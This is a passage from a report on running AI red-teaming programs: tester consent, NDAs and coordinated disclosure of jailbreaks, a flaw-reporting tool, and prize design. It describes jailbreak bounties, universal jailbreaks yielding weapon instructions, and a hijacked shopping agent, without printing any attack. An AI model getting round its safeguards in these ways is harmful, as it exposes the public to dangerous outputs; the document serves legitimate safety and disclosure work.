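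Withdrawing data gets harder with time. On the day of the test, the organizer can delete a transcript. Once it has published the transcript in a dataset, other people may have copies that it can't delete. After a developer has trained a model on the transcript, removing its influence completely could require retraining the model without it. An auditor told Singh and colleagues that full training costs millions of dollars and that red teaming findings would not justify it, so a developer is very unlikely to do it for one tester. The organizer should promise only what it can deliver. It could hold all transcripts for 30 days, delete any that testers withdraw, and only then share the rest. If a tester withdraws later, it could still leave their transcripts out of new releases.

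Personal details can improve a test but put the tester's privacy at risk. One student at DEF CON asked a model about her small hometown in India, which she said even Google didn't know, and got only a general answer. It was a good test, but the town's name could help anyone reading the transcript identify her. A ban on personal details would rule out tests like hers, and would also have hidden the biased answers that people at DEF CON triggered by accident. Organizers can instead give testers invented people to play, and search the transcripts for personal details before sharing them. Deleting names isn't enough, since a small town, a college and an age may together identify someone. Testers also can't consent on behalf of other people whose details they type in, such as a neighbor's medical history.

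Most contests exclude minors, but ticking a box marked "I am 18" is weak evidence of age. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, for a model-comparison site separate from Gray Swan's, accepts anyone who is 18 or old enough to make a contract. That rule makes the agreement binding but doesn't address whether the content is suitable for minors. At a live event, staff can check ages at the door. College enrollment is not reliable proof of age, because some American community college students are still in high school. If an organizer wants younger testers, it should run a separate session with mild tasks and no stored transcripts, and get both a parent's permission and the child's own agreement.

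Students may also feel they have to take part. Community college students attended the DEF CON event, and the ones Singh and colleagues quote liked a lot about it. Nothing in their accounts suggests that anyone forced them to go. But a student whose lecturer organizes the trip may worry that refusing will affect her grade. The lecturer should offer another task for the same credit and shouldn't see which option each student chose.

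An employer should keep managers from seeing who signs up, so that employees feel less pressure to join. Gray Swan bars its own staff from winning prizes, which keeps the contest fair but doesn't relieve that pressure. Its rules also make entrants promise that no current or former employment contract conflicts with the license they grant. A programmer at another company may not know whether she can truthfully promise this if her employer claims rights over her inventions.

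Consent is hardest to handle when testers may learn dangerous information, because they can't forget it after they leave the test. The danger also falls mostly on other people. If a tester reads instructions for a poison, the people someone might use it on haven't agreed to that risk. The tester's consent is therefore not a good enough reason to show such material to the public. A public event should use tasks in which even complete success reveals nothing dangerous. In a private program, the organizer should tell applicants which subjects they may encounter and whether they will have to keep secrets afterward. All testers should know to stop, make no copies and tell the staff if they come across something dangerous by accident.

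### Click-through agreements and signed contracts

Public events usually get consent through a click. Under Gray Swan's 2024 terms, anyone who creates an account acknowledges by doing so that they have read and understood the agreement. Arena's terms go further and treat anyone who browses the website as having read them, though visitors have to open the website to read the terms. A record of a click shows that someone using an account accepted the terms at a certain time, but not whether that person read them.

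A contest needs its own short agreement, because some of a company's general terms would be hard to consent to even after a careful reading. People who joined Gray Swan's DEF CON 33 contest had to accept its terms of service, which the company wrote mainly for business customers. Under those terms, users agree to whatever the privacy policy says at the time, including changes the company hasn't written yet. The terms also forbid using its services for "offensive, or obscene activity", which a red teaming contest may ask for.

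Private programs usually have a signed contract, such as the NDA for OpenAI's biology bounty. A signed contract is better evidence of who agreed to what, and the tester has time to ask questions or see a lawyer. But testers may still be poorly informed. Applicants to Anthropic's biology bounty, for example, have to decide before they can see the questions.

Testers may also fail to foresee how a contract will restrict them. Contracted testers told Singh and colleagues that they often chose not to raise a safety issue with the company that had hired them, because they feared that if they did, the NDA would stop them from speaking or writing about it later.

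| What the organizer wants to show | Click-through agreement | Signed contract |
|---|---|---|
| This person agreed | Weak evidence, since anyone could have used the account | Strong evidence if the organizer checked identity |
| They agreed to these terms | Good evidence if the organizer kept the version they saw | Good evidence, since both sides can keep a copy |
| They understood | Very doubtful | More likely, but not certain |
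| They were free to refuse | Doubtful if a teacher or employer brought them | Doubtful if they depend on the income |
| They knew what they would see | Depends on the briefing | Doubtful if the tasks stay secret until they sign |

Either method would work better with a short conversation in which the organizer asks each tester who will keep the transcript, whether a company may train on it, and how to withdraw. If many testers get an answer wrong, the explanation needs rewriting.

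### What public-interest testing owes its participants

Singh and colleagues ask whether red teaming treats the public as people to protect or as "a resource being used". They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events in 2023 and 2024. Zuri, a student who took part at DEF CON, liked the idea of giving more people a say in AI but worried that participants might not know enough to consent. She also worried that the companies were "just harvesting data", and thought the data was worth far more to them than the feedback.

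The interviewees are not a representative sample, so we can't tell how many participants shared Zuri's worry. The organizers released the conversations and the developers said they would use them, which partly supports her. The transcripts therefore had value beyond the event, and participants needed to know that to judge whether the exchange was fair, although this doesn't show that anyone took part without consenting.

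The report implies that organizers owe participants more than a clear consent form, including an account of what happened after the testing. Developers rarely told outside consultants what they had done about the problems the consultants found. One tester heard that a company might use his prompts to update its safety filters, but he never learned whether it had.

Organizers also owe beginners a chance to learn, because someone who doesn't know what a language model is will struggle to understand what it means to train one on her words. A participant at the event in Tulsa's Greenwood district compared it to giving "caviar to a baby", because most people in the room had little or no experience.

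Singh and colleagues also object that public events usually let people judge only systems that companies have already built. They compare this to flagging posts on social media, which turns people's concerns into labels for a dataset. Not everyone they interviewed wanted deeper public involvement. A government expert on AI risk thought people don't care about design details and "just want to be protected". Both views are compatible with honest consent. An organizer that only wants transcripts can ask for them, as long as it doesn't advertise the event as a chance to shape the product.

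### A consent checklist for a two-hour event

Suppose a public library and a bus company invite 40 adults to spend an evening attacking the company's new travel chatbot. The library sets aside the first 15 minutes for consent and works through this list beforehand.

1. Is this research on people? The library only wants a list of the chatbot's faults, so it probably doesn't need ethics review. If a local university asks to study how the testers behave, it must get its own approval first.
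2. What might testers see? The poster warns of wrong travel advice and possibly insults. The tasks don't ask for anything violent or sexual.
3. What will the library log? It keeps every message and reply under a random number printed on a card. It doesn't record names with the transcripts.
4. Who owns the transcripts, and who may use them? Testers keep their rights and let the library and the bus company use the transcripts to find and fix faults. Training and publication each have a separate box, which testers can leave empty and still take part.
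5. How will staff check identity? They look at proof of age at the door and keep no copies. The scoreboard shows nicknames.
6. Can testers change their minds? They can leave at any time and keep the bus voucher that everyone gets on arrival. For 14 days, they can have their transcript deleted by emailing the number on their card. The bus company receives nothing until then, and the form explains that later withdrawal may not reach every copy.
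7. What about personal details? Each tester gets an invented passenger with a name, address and travel pass. Staff remove any real details before sharing the transcripts.
8. Does anyone feel obliged to come? The bus company doesn't ask its drivers to attend, and its managers don't see the guest list. Teachers can't give credit for attendance.
9. What if something dangerous appears? The tester raises a hand, and a member of staff closes the session and secures the transcript.
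10. Do testers understand? Staff read the main points aloud, offer a translation, and ask everyone three questions before handing out the cards.
11. What will testers hear afterward? The library promises to post a list of the faults within two months, with the bus company's response to each. It also gives the name of someone who will deal with complaints.

If 12 of the 40 testers leave the training box empty, the bus company can train on at most 28 transcripts. It can still look for faults in all 40, except any that testers withdraw. The library should separate the two groups of transcripts before sending them, because it can't rely on the company to do so later.

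## Setting the terms for secrecy and publication

Testers who agree to secrecy need to know what they must keep secret and for how long. If a tester publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone can copy it. But if nobody ever publishes the results, customers don't learn that the safeguard failed, governments can't tell how often such failures happen, and other developers may keep selling models with the same flaw.

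### What three programs allow

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications" under an NDA. Because the NDA covers communications, a tester can't publish OpenAI's reply if the company rejects a report she thinks is valid. The permanent program that replaced this bounty also requires an NDA, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe what that NDA covers.

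Anthropic gives more detail about the NDA for its model safety bounty. Testers may reveal that the program exists and that they are in it. They need the company's express consent to reveal the test questions, how the classifiers work, who else is taking part, or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic sets no end date for these duties. It may indefinitely store, share and publish whatever testers submit. The company could therefore publish a paper about a tester's jailbreak while the tester still needed permission to mention it.

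Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic confirms in its announcement that researchers can submit these jailbreaks through HackerOne but does not discuss publication, so the detailed terms here come only from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

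Their account is plausible because Anthropic has similar rules for its ordinary security bounty. In its May 2026 policy for that bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. But researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they reveal a flaw in its systems, and the company sets no deadline for giving it. If the confirmation never came, a researcher who followed the rules would have to stay silent for as long as under an NDA.

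| | OpenAI GPT-5.5 biology bounty | Anthropic model safety bounty | Anthropic cyber jailbreak program |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA? | Yes | Yes | No |
| May testers publish after a fix? | No exception announced | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| May testers warn another developer? | No exception announced | No exception announced | Yes |

### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

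These programs cover only biology and the cyber safeguards of one model. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent can't report it to them, and most developers' public programs won't accept the report either.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's security bounty both exclude jailbreaks. In 2024, OpenAI directed people to report safety problems in models through a separate form because, it said, such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

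According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's program defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three. Google directs reports of content violations to other channels.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of those channels, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them describe a method that worked on many questions. SpaceXAI asks people to report model problems by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

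Excluding jailbreaks from a program doesn't keep them secret. A researcher who can't join any program hasn't agreed to stay quiet, and if a company ignores her emails, she may decide that posting the jailbreak is the only way to get it fixed.

### The case against indefinite NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to NDAs that continue after the developer has fixed the flaw. Under the older custom in computer security, a researcher kept quiet for a few months but could privately warn other affected companies during that time. An NDA with no end date and no exceptions prevents the researcher from warning those companies or ever disclosing the flaw publicly.

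Losing the freedom to warn other companies is more dangerous. Suppose a tester in OpenAI's biology bounty finds a jailbreak that also works on Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether she could tell Anthropic under the NDA. A cautious tester will assume she can't, because OpenAI could sue her. A criminal who discovers the same method can use it on both models.

They also argue that strict terms can cause leaks, because jailbreakers who dislike the terms can post their findings on X instead. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

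Nobody knows how many capable testers NDAs deter. The online critics whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote might not have found a jailbreak even without an NDA.

The two authors have their own interests in this dispute. Barton-Cooper has found serious universal jailbreaks in several families of models and would get more public credit under looser rules. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. An organization like his might get work from the independent body the two propose, but FAR.AI could also lose some of its existing work by criticizing OpenAI's terms in public. Their quotations are accurate, and readers can check the disputed wording on the companies' own pages.

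### Why developers want secrecy

One good reason for developers to keep a jailbreak secret is that publication makes it more dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July, includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A method that is already public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets zero.

Some jailbreaks also have no quick fix. Anthropic's scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to block. A strict 60-day limit on secrecy could run out while such a jailbreak still worked.

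Anthropic doesn't explain why its NDA covers resolved jailbreaks, but a plausible reason is that a slightly changed version may get past the fix, and the original may still work on a competitor's model. A blocked jailbreak can also show attackers where to look for another. The test questions need protection too, because a list of questions that a safeguard must block could guide someone trying to make a weapon.

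Independent testers who want more openness also keep some details secret. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce (2026) may withhold details that would help people make chemical or biological weapons, as well as some attack prompts so that it can later check whether a fix works. Transluce has no model to sell, so its caution supports the developers' case for secrecy.

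These reasons justify long secrecy about methods, questions and dangerous answers, but they don't justify everything in Anthropic's NDA, which also covers "any other information related to the Program" unless the company specifically permits its disclosure. A tester could break this rule by saying that Anthropic took four months to answer her, even though that information wouldn't help anyone attack the model.

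### How coordinated disclosure works in software

After years of argument, computer security researchers and companies reached a compromise between publishing security flaws immediately and keeping them secret permanently. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped run the system since 1988. It accepts reports, brings affected companies together and publishes warnings.

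Suppose a researcher discovers that a flaw in a lock company's software lets her open hotel doors.

1. She reports the flaw to the company in private, with the steps to reproduce it. If other companies' locks might share the flaw, she can also go to CERT/CC.
2. The company confirms the flaw and works out which of its products have it.
3. She and the company agree on an embargo, a period during which neither will publish the flaw.
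4. CERT/CC warns other affected companies under the same embargo, so that they can prepare their own fixes.
5. The companies release patches, and hotels install them.
6. She publishes her findings. CERT/CC can issue a public note and a CVE ID, a standard number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

The embargo protects hotels while the company works on a fix, and its end date gives the company a reason to hurry. Transluce, for example, generally publishes security flaws in public AI systems within 60 days of telling the developer. It will agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw.

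### Where the process fits models badly

A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so its developer has to test whether a jailbreak still works after a fix, and a few failed attempts don't prove much. A jailbreak that fails in all 50 attempts could still have a success rate of almost 6%, by the same calculation that gave 1.6% for Anthropic's private test. The tester and developer should agree at the start how many attempts, and which variations on the method, must fail before they call the flaw fixed.

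It is also hard to know whom to warn about a jailbreak. A lock company can check whether its products contain a faulty piece of code, but someone has to try a jailbreak on each model to find out whether it works. If five developers need to fix the flaw, the slowest can hold up publication. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't fix the copies people already have. Transluce treats this as a reason to withhold dangerous details.

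A developer that runs its chatbot on its own computers can update it for everyone at once, so users don't need to know how a jailbreak worked to get the fix. In that respect, publication is less urgent for them than for hotels, which need to hear about a software flaw so that they know to install the patch. Chatbot users may still want to know that a safeguard failed when they choose which company to trust.

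An embargo can do more harm than good for some flaws. If a chatbot tends to encourage users' delusions, for example, a public warning could help families immediately and would give criminals almost nothing, while a fix might take years of research. Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of problems like this. It treats only the most serious safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, like software vulnerabilities. Organizers should make a similar distinction, because a secrecy rule strict enough for weapon recipes would be too strict for bad advice.

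### Narrower NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but limiting what they cover. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but testers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or had a reasonable time to do so. Testers could also report the flaw to government bodies and to other developers whose models share it.

Each exception makes a leak more likely. If every organization that receives a jailbreak has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, telling three organizations creates about a 6% chance of at least one leak, and telling ten creates about an 18% chance. That risk is worth taking to protect a model that millions of people use, but it is much harder to justify for a company whose model probably doesn't have the flaw. The exception should therefore require some evidence that the other model is vulnerable.

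General descriptions also need care, because a tester who announces which part of a safeguard she got around may save an attacker weeks of work. A developer could ask to read her account before she publishes it, but should be able to remove only details that would help an attacker.

An organizer could use a clause like this:

> You may say at any time that you took part in this program. If you find a serious flaw, you may report it in confidence to a government body responsible for AI or public safety, and to any developer whose model you have good reason to think is affected. Once we have fixed the flaw, or 60 days after your report if that comes sooner, you may publish what kind of harm it allowed, how serious it was, when you reported it, and whether and when we fixed it. If publishing sooner would put people in danger, we may ask the independent reviewer named in these terms to extend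 the 60 days. You may not publish working prompts, dangerous answers or our test questions. We may ask you to remove other details only if they would help someone attack a model.

The independent reviewer matters because a developer that can extend the deadline by itself can keep the secret forever.

### A shared clearinghouse

Even with a better NDA, a tester would have to find every affected developer herself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over this work. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, check who sent them, and grade them by a common standard. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the tester publish with credit. It would also publish figures on how often each model failed and how long the fixes took.

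Because developers would pay for the rewards, the clearinghouse could be reluctant to embarrass them. Its rules should therefore require it to publish the figures whether or not the developers like them.

AI companies may already share some information about flaws with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement that allows its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do so. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Companies could be doing it privately, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much members use the agreement.

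The US government has its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) announced in July to coordinate the reporting and patching of cyber vulnerabilities. The Treasury helps manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Gold Eagle may not accept jailbreaks, because the White House presents it as a system for flaws that software makers can patch. Its legal basis was also uncertain at launch. The Record reports that a senior official urged Congress to renew a law the program depends on, which was due to expire in September.

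### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers released in July 2026, does part of the clearinghouse's job by letting someone send one report to several organizations. It grew out of the proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel introduced in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

To design the tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organizations might spend a day or more filling in forms.

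FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it shows only the relevant questions. Six answers are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

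The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other computer systems can read. It suggests which developers, databases and government agencies should receive the report, but the reporter makes the final choice. People can also download the report and send it themselves, without giving their names or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.

A tester could report a flaw to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts and the university's AI security team review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This could solve the problem of finding everyone to warn, since a tester usually can't check which other products share a flaw.

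FLARE-AI can't do all of this reliably yet. It launched as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations, while its makers were still connecting the rest. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped the designers remove confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

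They also warn that attackers may target any system that collects reports of unpatched flaws in one place. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but each recipient still needs to keep its copy safe. Using FLARE-AI doesn't release a tester from an NDA. If her contract forbids her to tell a second developer about a jailbreak, sending that developer a report through FLARE-AI would break the contract.

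### One flaw in three models

Suppose Hana, a microbiologist, joins developer A's biology bounty under an NDA worded like Anthropic's. On May 1, she finds a universal jailbreak in A's model and discovers that it also works on models from developers B and C, which allow outside testing without an NDA.

The table compares what she can do under A's NDA with what she could do if all three companies used coordinated disclosure with a 60-day embargo.

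| Date | Under A's NDA | Under coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | She reports the jailbreak to A and asks for written consent to warn B and C | She reports it to all three and proposes to publish on June 30 |
| May 20: A fixes its model | She may not tell the public, even though A is now safe | She waits, because publishing could endanger users of B and C |
| June 30 | She may still say only that the program exists and that she is in it | B has finished its fix. C shows her its progress and asks for another month, which she grants |
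| July 30 | Nothing changes unless A gives consent | C has finished. She publishes the kind of harm, the three companies' names and the dates of their fixes |

The NDA could prevent B and C from learning about the flaw at all. Hana could argue that a flaw in B's own model is not A's secret. But the NDA covers "any jailbreaks", and she used the same method on all three models, so she would be taking a legal risk by telling B. A's terms let it share what testers submit, so it could warn B and C itself, but it has no duty to do so. If A takes three weeks to answer Hana's request for consent, B's and C's models may remain open to attack during that time.

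The NDA also affects whether Hana can tell a government. Anthropic's published terms contain no exception for disclosure to governments, so she should ask A's permission or get legal advice before contacting a body such as AISI. Under coordinated disclosure, she could tell AISI on May 1 if it agreed to keep the method confidential.

If C never replies, coordinated disclosure leaves her with a difficult choice. Publishing on June 30 that C's biology safeguard can be bypassed would tell criminals which model to attack, but staying silent would reward C for ignoring her. She could ask CERT/CC or AISI to contact C first. If that failed, she could say publicly that C had not answered a serious safety report, without revealing the subject or the method. She should keep the working prompts secret even after all three companies have fixed the problem, because the prompts might still work on a fourth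 company's model.

Hana would have had more freedom if she had found the jailbreak before joining A's program. She could have warned all three developers first, though A might then have refused to reward her. A tester who already has a method that might work on several models should ask in writing, before signing an NDA, whether it would stop her from warning the other developers.

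## Setting prizes, pay and recognition

A tester who signs an NDA gives up some freedom to publish, and may spend weeks on a jailbreak that never works. An organizer needs to give good testers a reason to accept this. Money is one reason, but many people attacked chatbots before anyone offered to pay them.

### Why people take part

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 of these people about their motives. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are almost four years old. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, security professionals, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

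Most of the red teamers attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One of them would wonder whether a model might do something, then spend an hour or two trying variations. Many also worried about harm, including one who wanted the public to see that developers didn't have their models under control. Some did the work as part of a job, and one hoped to be hired for it. Many enjoyed the attention, and one person's joke post reached about 100,000 people.

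People who hunt for ordinary software bugs are more interested in money. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters in 2019 to list what mattered to them about bug bounties. They then had 159 hunters rate the items and interviewed 24 hunters in depth.

The researchers used the ratings to give each benefit a score. The chance that a hunter values one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Money scored 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would put money above reputation about 80% of the time (0.191 / 0.239).

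| Benefit | Score | Chance that a hunter puts money above it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Career | 0.091 | 68% |
| Helping others | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |

Few hunters could live on what they earned. Of the 115 who reported their yearly income from bounties in the ratings survey, 33 made less than $1,000 and only 12 made $75,000 or more. Eight of the interviewees said other things mattered more than money. One sometimes looked for programs that paid nothing, because bugs were easier to find in them.

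Hunters choosing between programs cared even more about scope than about the reward. They cared much less about whether a program was private or public, and the interviewees were split almost evenly on which they preferred.

The two studies probably differ partly because they recruited different people. Inie and colleagues looked for people who posted jailbreaks online when hardly anyone paid for them, while Akgul and colleagues looked for people already in paid programs. Most participants in both studies were men, and neither team asked people who joined later AI bounties what attracted them.

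*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with at least 19 practitioners. Many had become interested in red teaming after seeing users get past safeguards and share the results. Others wanted to fill technical gaps or make models safer, or were responding to the needs of their organizations. So curiosity still drew people in after red teaming had become a profession.

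But curiosity may not be enough for long projects. Most of the amateurs Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Testers in Anthropic's later bounties took from 27 hours, on average, to 100 hours to find universal jailbreaks. An organizer can probably rely on curious volunteers to find easy failures, but should expect to pay for a search that takes weeks.

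### What higher rewards change

The best evidence on whether higher rewards produce better reports comes from Google, which raised the rewards in its main bug bounty in July 2024, tripling those for the most serious flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 957 bugs that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

After Google raised its rewards, it received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of roughly 37%. The researchers didn't find definitive statistical evidence that the higher rewards caused this rise in the total, but they found a clearer increase in the most valuable bugs. Some of these came from experienced hunters who had turned to more serious flaws, and others from a few very productive newcomers, though the overall number of newcomers didn't rise.

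Wang and most of her colleagues work at Google, so they had access to private data but were also judging their own company's program. The results also may not carry over to AI. Google was the only large company to raise its rewards in those months, so it may have attracted people who would otherwise have worked on another company's bounty. If every AI developer doubled its prizes at once, they would all compete for the same few experts.

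Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with online workers, in which bigger bonuses worked if people believed extra effort would improve their results. Testers who think that finding a universal jailbreak is mostly luck may not work much harder for a larger prize.

### Five ways to pay

An organizer can choose to pay only the first person or team to succeed. OpenAI did this in its 2025 biology bounty, which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered using several jailbreaks. This rule encourages speed and limits how much the organizer has to pay.

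*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that a single prize gives a group the best chance of finding a hidden object, though it isn't always best for the organizer. The model has only one object to find, whereas a developer usually wants to hear about every serious flaw. Once somebody has won the only prize, the other testers have little reason to continue.

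A single prize also discourages people from sharing ideas. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed often improved their attacks by adapting each other's, but a tester who is close to winning $25,000 has good reason not to post a half-finished method. The winner may also hold back a second jailbreak for the next bounty. Organizers can encourage cooperation by letting teams split a prize, and can offer smaller rewards for later jailbreaks that work differently.

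Paying for each accepted finding gives testers a reason to continue after their first success. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty works this way. The easiest way to abuse such a scheme is to report one flaw as several. A tester who learns to hijack a shopping agent could report separately that it will buy unwanted shoes, books and phones. To prevent this, Google counts all reports of the same underlying problem as one bug. It is often unclear whether two jailbreaks share a cause, so an organizer should say in advance whether it pays for each method or for each kind of harm.

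Testers may also submit many weak reports in the hope that some are accepted. OpenAI's bounty excludes flaws that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security. This saves money, but criminals can also find the easy flaws, so the organizer still needs another way to hear about them.

Duplicate reports are harder to reward fairly. If two people independently report the same flaw, most programs pay only the first, and the other has worked for nothing. But if programs paid everyone in full, a tester could give the flaw to five friends and have each of them report it. Four of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said it helped when a company added them to the original report, even without payment, because this assured them that the company wasn't lying about the duplicate.

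Payment per finding can also lead testers to hold back flaws they have found. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a bounty whose reward rises over time because the remaining bugs are harder to find. Hunters then have a reason to wait for a higher reward, but they risk someone else reporting the bug first.

For example, suppose a reward starts at $1,000 and rises by $20 a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that somebody else reports the flaw. A tester who already knows about the flaw would do best to wait about seven weeks, because until then each extra day adds more to the reward than the tester can expect to lose to a rival report. If the daily chance were 3%, the tester would do best to report immediately. A rival report is less likely when there are few testers, so an organizer with few testers should be especially careful about announcing that rewards will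 rise.

When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, it applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision. It also paid the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Testers who expect a company to do this again have less reason to delay reporting a flaw in the hope of a higher reward.

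A shared prize pool suits a contest with many small successes. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest divided $171,800 among people who broke the most agents, broke them fastest or were first to reach certain milestones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* says the contest used several leaderboards to encourage different strategies and levels of skill. The organizer knows the total cost in advance, but testers can't tell how much a success will earn them, since that depends on how well everyone else does.

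If Gray Swan had divided the money equally among the 62,000 successful attacks, each would have earned about $2.77. At that rate, it makes sense for testers to reuse a working attack with small changes. In the follow-up contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario before analyzing the results, but a copy with one word changed would have stayed in. An organizer could limit this kind of reuse by paying for only a tester's first few successes in each scenario.

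Hourly pay suits work better than bounties do when finding nothing is also informative. A biologist who spends a day checking a model's answers and finds nothing dangerous has done useful work, but would earn nothing from a bounty. OpenAI paid experts a salary to test GPT-4 before release, according to Rethink Priorities. Testers on hourly pay have no reason to hide or split up their findings, but they may work slowly or exaggerate their hours. They may also stick to routine attacks, since an original idea earns them nothing extra. The organizer can ask for a short record of what each tester tried, and add a bonus for finding serious flaws.

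Finally, an organizer can pay nothing. Its testers will then be people who can afford to work for free and who are curious, want to learn or care about the harm. If attention is their only reward, they will tend to look for failures that make good stories. Several people told Inie and colleagues that the outputs that get the most media and public attention, such as offensive language, might not be the most harmful. Unpaid testers can also copy a well-known jailbreak and present it as their own.

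### What a prize is worth to a tester

A large prize can amount to very low pay. Suppose a developer offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and a tester who works for 40 hours has a 2% chance of finding one. Her expected pay is 0.02 × $25,000 / 40, or $12.50 an hour. The 2% is invented, because nobody can know a tester's chance of success in advance.

Competition lowers each tester's expected pay if only the first success wins the prize. If 100 equally good testers each have a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. Each tester has an equal share of that 87%, or a 0.87% chance of being paid, and her expected pay falls to $5.42 an hour.

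For a prize V and n equal testers, each with a chance of success p and h hours of work, the formula is:

Expected hourly pay = V × [1 − (1 − p)^n] / (n × h)

| Prize | Testers | Each tester's chance of payment | Expected hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 1 | 2% | $12.50 |
| $25,000 | 100 | 0.87% | $5.42 |
| $50,000 | 1 | 2% | $25.00 |
| $50,000 | 100 | 0.87% | $10.84 |
| $50,000 | 200 | 0.49% | $6.14 |

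Doubling the prize doubles expected pay only if the number of testers stays the same. If the bigger prize raises that number from 100 to 200, expected pay rises by 72 cents an hour. With about 228 testers, expected pay is the same as before the prize doubled. The developer still benefits, because going from 100 to 200 testers raises the chance that somebody finds the jailbreak from 87% to 98%.

Skilled testers can expect to earn much more. If one of the 100 had a 20% chance of success and the rest still had 2%, that tester could expect about $54 an hour from a $25,000 prize. This may help explain why Google's increase attracted a few very productive people but not more newcomers overall.

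The formula assumes that testers succeed or fail independently, and that each successful tester is equally likely to be first. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) makes similar assumptions in a mathematical model of bounties, in which the prize goes to a randomly chosen person among those who found the bug. The paper also considers adding artificial bugs whose prizes and difficulty the organizer chooses. An AI developer could similarly plant a harmless secret in a test model and offer testers a small prize for extracting it. This would give testers a better chance of earning something and show the developer whether they were trying.

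Even a fair expected rate can be unattractive if the income is unreliable. At an expected $12.50 an hour, the lone tester in the example still has a 98% chance of earning nothing for a week's work. Five of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said uncertainty kept them from hunting full time, and four kept another job for financial stability.

Anthropic awarded $95,000 in its 2024 private bounty, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours participants spent. In its public test the next year, it awarded $55,000 over 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour, but all of the money went to the four successful participants.

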